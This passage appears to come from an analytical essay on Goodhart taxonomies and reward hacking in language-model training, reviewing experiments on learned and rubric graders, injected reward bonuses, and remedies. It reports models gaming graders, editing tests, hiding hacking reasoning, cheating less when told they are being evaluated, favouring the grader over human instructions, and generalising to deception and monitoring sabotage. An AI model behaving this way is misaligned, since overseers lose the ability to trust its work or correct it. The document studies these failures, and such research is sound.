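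Written reasoning may also leave out what led to the output. The 28 per cent of exploits without a rationale could have come from the same process as the rest. Rogero notes that penalising models for reasoning about hacks can lead them to obscure the reasoning and keep hacking. Even a report on finished work can be inaccurate. peralice found that Fable 5.2 appeared honest on some tasks partly because its descriptions gave different numbers from its code.

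Changing what a model believes about the grader is a better test than reading its reasoning. If gaming is only a habit, changing those beliefs should have little effect on it. Rogero summarises an experiment of this kind by OpenAI and Apollo Research, who fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred. When human instructions and the grader conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed.

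peralice tried something simpler. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. Sensitivity to information about the check is what an adversarial diagnosis predicts. But peralice tested only one change to the prompt, picked as the most "telling" from an earlier post, and the added line may also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome.

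These results make it reasonable to treat current reasoning models as agents in the limited sense of the cobra effect. They often search for ways to pass a check, and the search depends on what they know about the grader. That is enough to put the behavior in Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category, but it doesn't show that the models have a goal beyond the score.

The best candidate for such evidence is an Anthropic experiment, which Rogero also describes. Models that learned to game rewards in training became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, none of which is needed to pass a coding test. This spread was reduced when the training prompts told the model that reward hacking was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting, though later work found gaps in the protection. If the same exploits can lead to such different behaviour elsewhere,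 depending on how developers frame them, an edited test alone is poor evidence of a model's goals.

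## Does the taxonomy predict anything that a plain description would miss?

A plain description of reward gaming needs to state whether an error in the reward is systematic and whether it is reachable. An error is systematic if some recognisable feature of an output predicts it, and reachable if the policy produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. A Goodhart category is useful only if it correctly predicts something that doesn't already follow from these two facts.

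### Learned graders that check reasoning

In the common reading, learned rewards cause regressional drift, which should be fairly mild. Process reward models are a test of this reading because they are learned graders used for verification: neural networks that score each step of a solution.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, and they tested two such models in separate runs. The Skywork reward model estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its last estimate is the reward. This reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 out of 1, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. The Qwen reward model looks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score is the reward. This reward reached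 1.0 within 100 training steps, but accuracy fell to zero because the policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

The Qwen run is hard gaming of a learned grader, and the plain description predicts it. A grader that only looks for mistakes will find none in a reply that makes no mathematical claims. The extremal label fits such an unusual output, but gives no reason to expect an empty reply rather than elaborate nonsense. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post that proposes further categories, includes an example that matches the run more closely. An agent learning to cross a room walked out of bounds at once, because ending the episode scored zero and staying usually scored below zero. The intended behavior may have earned the highest reward, but the agent found it easier to avoid penalties than to earn rewards.

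Accuracy is less informative in the Skywork run, because the policy could solve hardly any of the problems to begin with. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so about 43 per cent of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain survived rewording, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved.

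Before training, style seemed to have almost no effect on the graders' scores, since rewording ordinary solutions usually changed them by less than 0.1. If style mattered little for ordinary solutions but a lot for optimised ones, that would support the extremal category. But the earlier test used a Skywork grader with 7 billion parameters, and the training run used one with 1.5 billion, so the change of grader may explain the difference.

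Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the graders by searching for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On the solutions used in the search, the small Skywork grader's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, whereas the Qwen grader's fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The attack thus made the Qwen grader look safer, although the policy trained against it failed faster. Which grader errors an optimiser can reach depends on what it can change. The attack could only add tokens to a flawed solution, while the policy could omit the solution.

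### Graders that follow a rubric

Rubric-based training is another mixed case. Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the share of the total weight that a response earns by meeting them. The judgement on each criterion is pass or fail, like a verifier's, but a learned language model makes it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. They used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three frontier models marked the same responses against the same criteria, but its marks were not used in training. On the starting policy's responses, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on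 92 per cent of both.

Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the policy had just started earning credit for and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

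On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Both graders were language models applying the same rubrics, so the type of signal can't explain why quality fell in only one case.

The kinds of mistakes the graders made, and their proportions, barely changed during training. In about a third of the mistakes, the grader gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response had met only one. The weak grader made roughly seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in similar proportions. This counts against a change of regime, which would probably bring new kinds of error. The policy seems to have found more and more ways to trigger the old ones. However, a language model sorted the mistakes into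 only six types, and these may be too coarse to show a change.

Better grading left some problems unsolved. When a panel of three models compared responses using the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with the strong medical grader on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the starting policy on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

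A likely reason is that 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only about 9 per cent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench's own rubrics also favour including things, so a rising score there doesn't show that the responses improved overall. Each setting had only one training run, and the judges without the rubric were also language models, with their own biases.

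A stronger grader fixes mistakes in applying a rubric's criteria, but not gaps in the criteria. The Goodhart categories don't separate these two problems. Padding could be causal or extremal whether it exploits a careless grader or satisfies an incomplete rubric.

### The same flaw with different results

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built the error into the reward. One language-model judge gave a clean score, and another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing and explicit self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy once for each feature on each of two datasets, for eight runs in total.

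All eight runs had what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, and the bonus was the same size in each. But the policy began to exploit the bonus at step 68 in one run and step 478 in another, and in two runs it never did.

Exploitation began earlier for features that were more closely associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. The researchers measured this association with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. On an instruction-following dataset, exploitation of the favoured words (odds ratio 1.09) began at step 116, of the format (0.86) at step 301, and of self-praise (0.53) at step 478. The three exploited features on HealthBench followed the same pattern. Their odds ratios were 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57, and exploitation began at steps 68, 91 and 460. A feature that accompanies good answers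 becomes more common as the policy learns to answer well, so the policy discovers the bonus sooner.

Exploitation then seemed to grow faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. When prompted directly, the untrained policy produced the favoured words every time but the format only 66 per cent of the time, and exploitation of the format grew most slowly. The six starting times come from single runs, so they are only suggestive, but they agree with Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger's effect depends on the behaviour that accompanies it.

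The damage also varied. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the clean reward. It scored 44.4 with the bonus for certain words but only 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. The same Goodhart label covers both bonus runs, even though the policy improved with the word bonus and got worse with the self-praise bonus.

### Remedies

If the categories describe different mechanisms, they should also require different remedies. The table compares the remedies each category implies with what happened in the experiments above and in earlier ones.

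| Remedy | Category that recommends it | Result | Best predictor of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or stronger grader | Regressional | Gao and colleagues found that quality fell more slowly. Mahmoud and colleagues found less exploitation, but the rubric gaps remained | Plain description of which errors came from the grader |
| Retraining on the policy's new outputs | Extremal | Wolf and colleagues prevented a collapse without using more data | Extremal or causal category |
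| KL penalty | Extremal | Acted like early stopping for Gao and colleagues, and prevented a collapse for Laidlaw and colleagues. In theory, leaves the hacked share on each pass-or-fail task unchanged | How far the exploit is from the starting policy |
| Stricter checks | Causal, in part | Helff and colleagues' renamed tasks kept the gap near zero. Thaman's safeguards cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent | Plain description of the loophole |
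| Audits | Causal, in part | Reduced unearned reward for Wang, Du and colleagues, and kept nearly all outputs right in Moya and colleagues' digit task | Whether the error is systematic |
| Length penalty | None | Lowered the win rate in Wang, Du and colleagues' experiment | Causal link between length and content |

The taxonomy adds most to a plain description when the reward model is being retrained. Someone who knows only that the model overrates long answers might collect more comparisons of long and short answers from any source. The extremal category implies that the comparisons should come from the optimised policy, because the reward model has rarely seen outputs like that policy's. Wolf and colleagues' experiment supported this, although the causal category predicts the same result.

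The length penalty led to answers that outside judges liked less. The plain description would not predict this, since penalising length seems the obvious repair for a reward model that overrates it. Gao and colleagues' example of causal Goodhart suggests why it happened: a policy under pressure to write less may cut the information that made good answers long. The explanation depends on the causal diagram, which a designer could draw without the name "causal Goodhart", but the taxonomy at least suggests drawing one.

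The effect of a KL penalty on an exploit depends on how far the policy must move from its starting point to adopt it. Suppose the starting policy shows some behaviour with probability p. If it switches to that behaviour entirely and changes nothing else, its KL divergence from the start is log(1/p). Complete adoption therefore requires a divergence of 4.6 nats for an exploit that appears in 1 response in 100, and 13.8 nats for one that appears in 1 in a million. A limit of 10 nats rules out complete adoption of the rare exploit but not of the common one. Someone who uses the extremal label carefully would reach the same conclusion, because an exploit that common is hardly outside the familiar range. But they would first have to measure how common it is, and they could then draw the conclusion from that measurement without the label.

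*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart looks easiest to overcome, since one can "just use Bayes". This correction can change which output wins only if some outputs are harder to judge than others. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An output that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, while one scoring 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 2.0. The correction picks the lower-scoring output, but the designer has to know where the errors are large, which is again something a plain description would cover. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of whether a prior can anticipate problems in proposals that were optimised to look good to that same prior.

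Developers can get some protection from reward gaming without diagnosing it. Mahmoud and colleagues generated answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy learned to write such answers unprompted. With the weak graders, it stopped narrowing or widened again around the time the panel's reward peaked. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of that peak, so developers could have used it to decide when to stop training. They could not have used the grader's own reward this way, because it kept rising until almost the end.

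### Theories of what the score leaves out

The rubric results resemble an older theorem about incomplete goals. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system a proxy that includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue A, engagement quality B, diversity of content C and community well-being D. The true goal is V = A + B + C + D, subject to A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. If the proxy is U = A + B, then the best true value possible at a given score is

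V = U + √(200 − U²)

True value is 18.8 at a score of 6, rises to 20 at a score of 10, then falls to 16 at a score of 14 and 14.1 at the maximum score. It falls even though the proxy measures its two attributes without error. Garrabrant's boundary example of extremal Goodhart shows the same rise and fall, but this model also predicts that the loss will appear in the attributes nobody scored.

The general theorem is more pessimistic. Under its conditions, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad, whatever the optimisation method. The theorem requires that gains in any one attribute eventually stop making up for the resulting losses in others, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. It therefore doesn't apply if omitted attributes can get only slightly worse.

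Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding the omitted attributes constant or updating the proxy at regular intervals so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. The guarantee for updating assumes that the system never worsens an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees. Without this assumption, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the system off immediately. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their work with other proposals to limit optimisation power.

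The theory suggests that adding a conciseness criterion to a rubric would shift some of the loss to another quality the rubric omits, which doesn't follow from the Goodhart categories. The prediction depends on real trade-offs between qualities, however. An answer can't easily be both exhaustive and short, but a complete answer can still be correct, so the fall in factual correctness needs a further explanation, such as the limited ability of a small model.

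Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion with a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers neglect tasks that their employer can't measure. An AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. If w is a quality's true importance and r its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if the quality had the weight

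- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it
- (1 − λ)w if it doesn't

where λ is how far the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to the true goal. Suppose that two qualities are equally important, with w = 1, that the evaluation measures only one of them, with r = 1, and that each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into the measured quality, and total value is 5 per cent below the best possible. With λ = 0.9, it puts in 99 per cent and the loss is 23 per cent.

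This covers both padding and special-casing. Many graders measure conciseness badly, and a test suite doesn't measure correctness on untested inputs at all.

For each quality, Wang and Huang define a distortion index, which is the weight the agent acts on divided by the true weight. Developers could estimate this index before training by calculating how a reward model's score responds to each quality. The Goodhart categories don't provide a comparable forecast for a particular reward model. Results from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* broadly support the idea of forecasting from a reward model's scores, because the proxies' scores on the starting policies' outputs predicted most of the habits the policies later developed.

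However, one of their rules for using the index is wrong. They write that a measured quality gets too much effort if and only if its index is above 1. In the example with λ = 0.5, the measured quality has an index of exactly 1 but gets 80 per cent of the effort instead of the ideal 50. The correct threshold depends on the other qualities and is about 0.79 in this example.

Wang and Huang's theory also predicts that reward hacking gets worse as agents gain tools. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create 55 things to check (10 tools and 45 pairs), and 100 tools create 5,050. With one check per tool, coverage falls from 18 to 2 per cent. They conclude that severity grows without bound, but this doesn't follow from coverage alone, because most of the unchecked interactions might matter very little. They propose giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody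 scores, but don't report having tried it.

They further conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents start to put effort into weakening the evaluation itself, because the returns from honest work have diminished so much that manipulation brings more reward. Greater capability could then make the outcome worse for the designers. Their proof is incomplete. The manipulation they consider is writing outputs that are hard to assess, and they explicitly exclude changes to the evaluator's code, so the theory doesn't cover edited tests.

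### Sorting by target or by the designers' mistake

In their survey, Wang and colleagues classify reward gaming by what the policy exploits. At the feature level, the policy exaggerates surface traits such as length or agreement. At the representation level, it takes a shortcut that gets the same score as real work, such as guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning. At the evaluator level, it manipulates the judge, and at the environment level, it changes the tests, logs or tools that the evaluation relies on.

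According to this scheme, a score compresses many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score. For example, the Fibonacci function with three stored values can score the same as a genuine one. Training then favours whichever output is easier to produce. Unlike the Goodhart taxonomy, the scheme predicts an order, in which policies move from features towards the environment as they become more capable.

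The evidence for this order is mixed. Editing tests requires the ability to use files, and stronger reasoning models have found exploits by reading the checking script. But some of the newest models cheat less than their rivals in Gray Swan's tests, so capability alone doesn't determine how often a model uses such methods.

Classifying cases by what the agent targets is more useful for choosing a defence than the Goodhart labels are. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the process that produces the reward from gaming a reward function that works as written. More hidden tests would catch stored answers but wouldn't help if the agent can overwrite the result file. Preventing that requires write protection, which wouldn't stop the agent from storing answers. Calling both cases adversarial, or both causal, still leaves open what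 the agent exploited, which has to be known before choosing a defence.

A different revision classifies failures by the designers' mistake. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, presents work done at the organisation Convergence Analysis. The designers may be wrong about which things affect which (structure), about the form of a relationship (function) or about the distribution of chance factors (randomness). For each mistake, the scheme also asks when it arose:

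- **Learning failure:** the designers' model was wrong from the start.
- **Transfer failure:** the model was right at first, but the world changed before they used it.
- **Non-interference failure:** the model would have stayed right if their own intervention hadn't disturbed something it left out.

Mateusz treats causal Goodhart as a mistake about structure, extremal Goodhart as a mistake about function, and adversarial Goodhart as a change in the environment. In regressional Goodhart, optimisation raises the error as well as the true goal, so Mateusz gives the optimiser a direct route to the measure that bypasses the target. Surprisingly, this means regressional Goodhart isn't a mistake about randomness, since nothing the designers do affects pure chance. The direct route suits padding well, because a policy can choose to write longer answers.

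Unlike the other schemes, the question of timing predicts when the designers could have noticed the problem. A reward model's bias towards length is a learning failure, so a test before training can find it. A test suite that works until the policy edits it is a non-interference failure. Checking the suite beforehand would find nothing wrong, so the designers have to check what the policy can change.

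Under this scheme, a result is a Goodhart failure only if the designers would have acted differently had they understood it. In the bell-curve model, the highest-scoring option is still the best choice after accounting for noise, so designers who understood the result would still choose it. Such a case is therefore not a failure under the scheme, although Manheim and Garrabrant count it as a Goodhart effect.

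### Objections to the taxonomy itself

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also argues that regressional Goodhart is hardly Goodhart's law. A very tall person is still likely to be better at basketball than someone of ordinary height, so height is still a good measure of basketball ability. The taxonomy merely names the fact that imperfect measurement leads to imperfect choices. Karwowski and colleagues' definition would also exclude such cases, since it requires an initial improvement followed by a decline.

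One reply is that the correlation among the top scorers, which Majka and El-Mhamdi studied, does collapse. The post anticipates this reply but expresses doubt that Garrabrant had it in mind, and the collapse doesn't change the designers' best choice. A stronger reply is that when the error is heavy-tailed, selection can eliminate the entire gain. The objection is therefore convincing for the bell-curve model but not for regressional Goodhart in general.

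The post also objects that the adversarial category is too broad. It could cover a worker who responds to a badly designed bonus, an executive who falsifies earnings and an AI system that takes over its own reward channel. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that the later paper with Manheim divides the category by how the regulator and the agent behave. In a comment under the post, Manheim agreed that adversarial Goodhart was less clear than the rest and needed more work. He added that a single agent could also produce any failure involving several agents, with misaligned goals or poor coordination as the cause. This answers the objection by giving up the idea that "adversarial" names a separate mechanism. Calling a language model's failure adversarial then doesn't specify whether the policy padded an answer, stored the expected outputs or edited a file.

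The post's remaining complaint is that the taxonomy defines some categories by statistics and the adversarial one by agents. Mixing these criteria makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. Its author came to accept this as probably the best anyone can do with such a varied phenomenon. Manheim's comment suggests a better answer, which is to use the adversarial label only to describe the agent's aims, so it can overlap with the other categories without contradiction.
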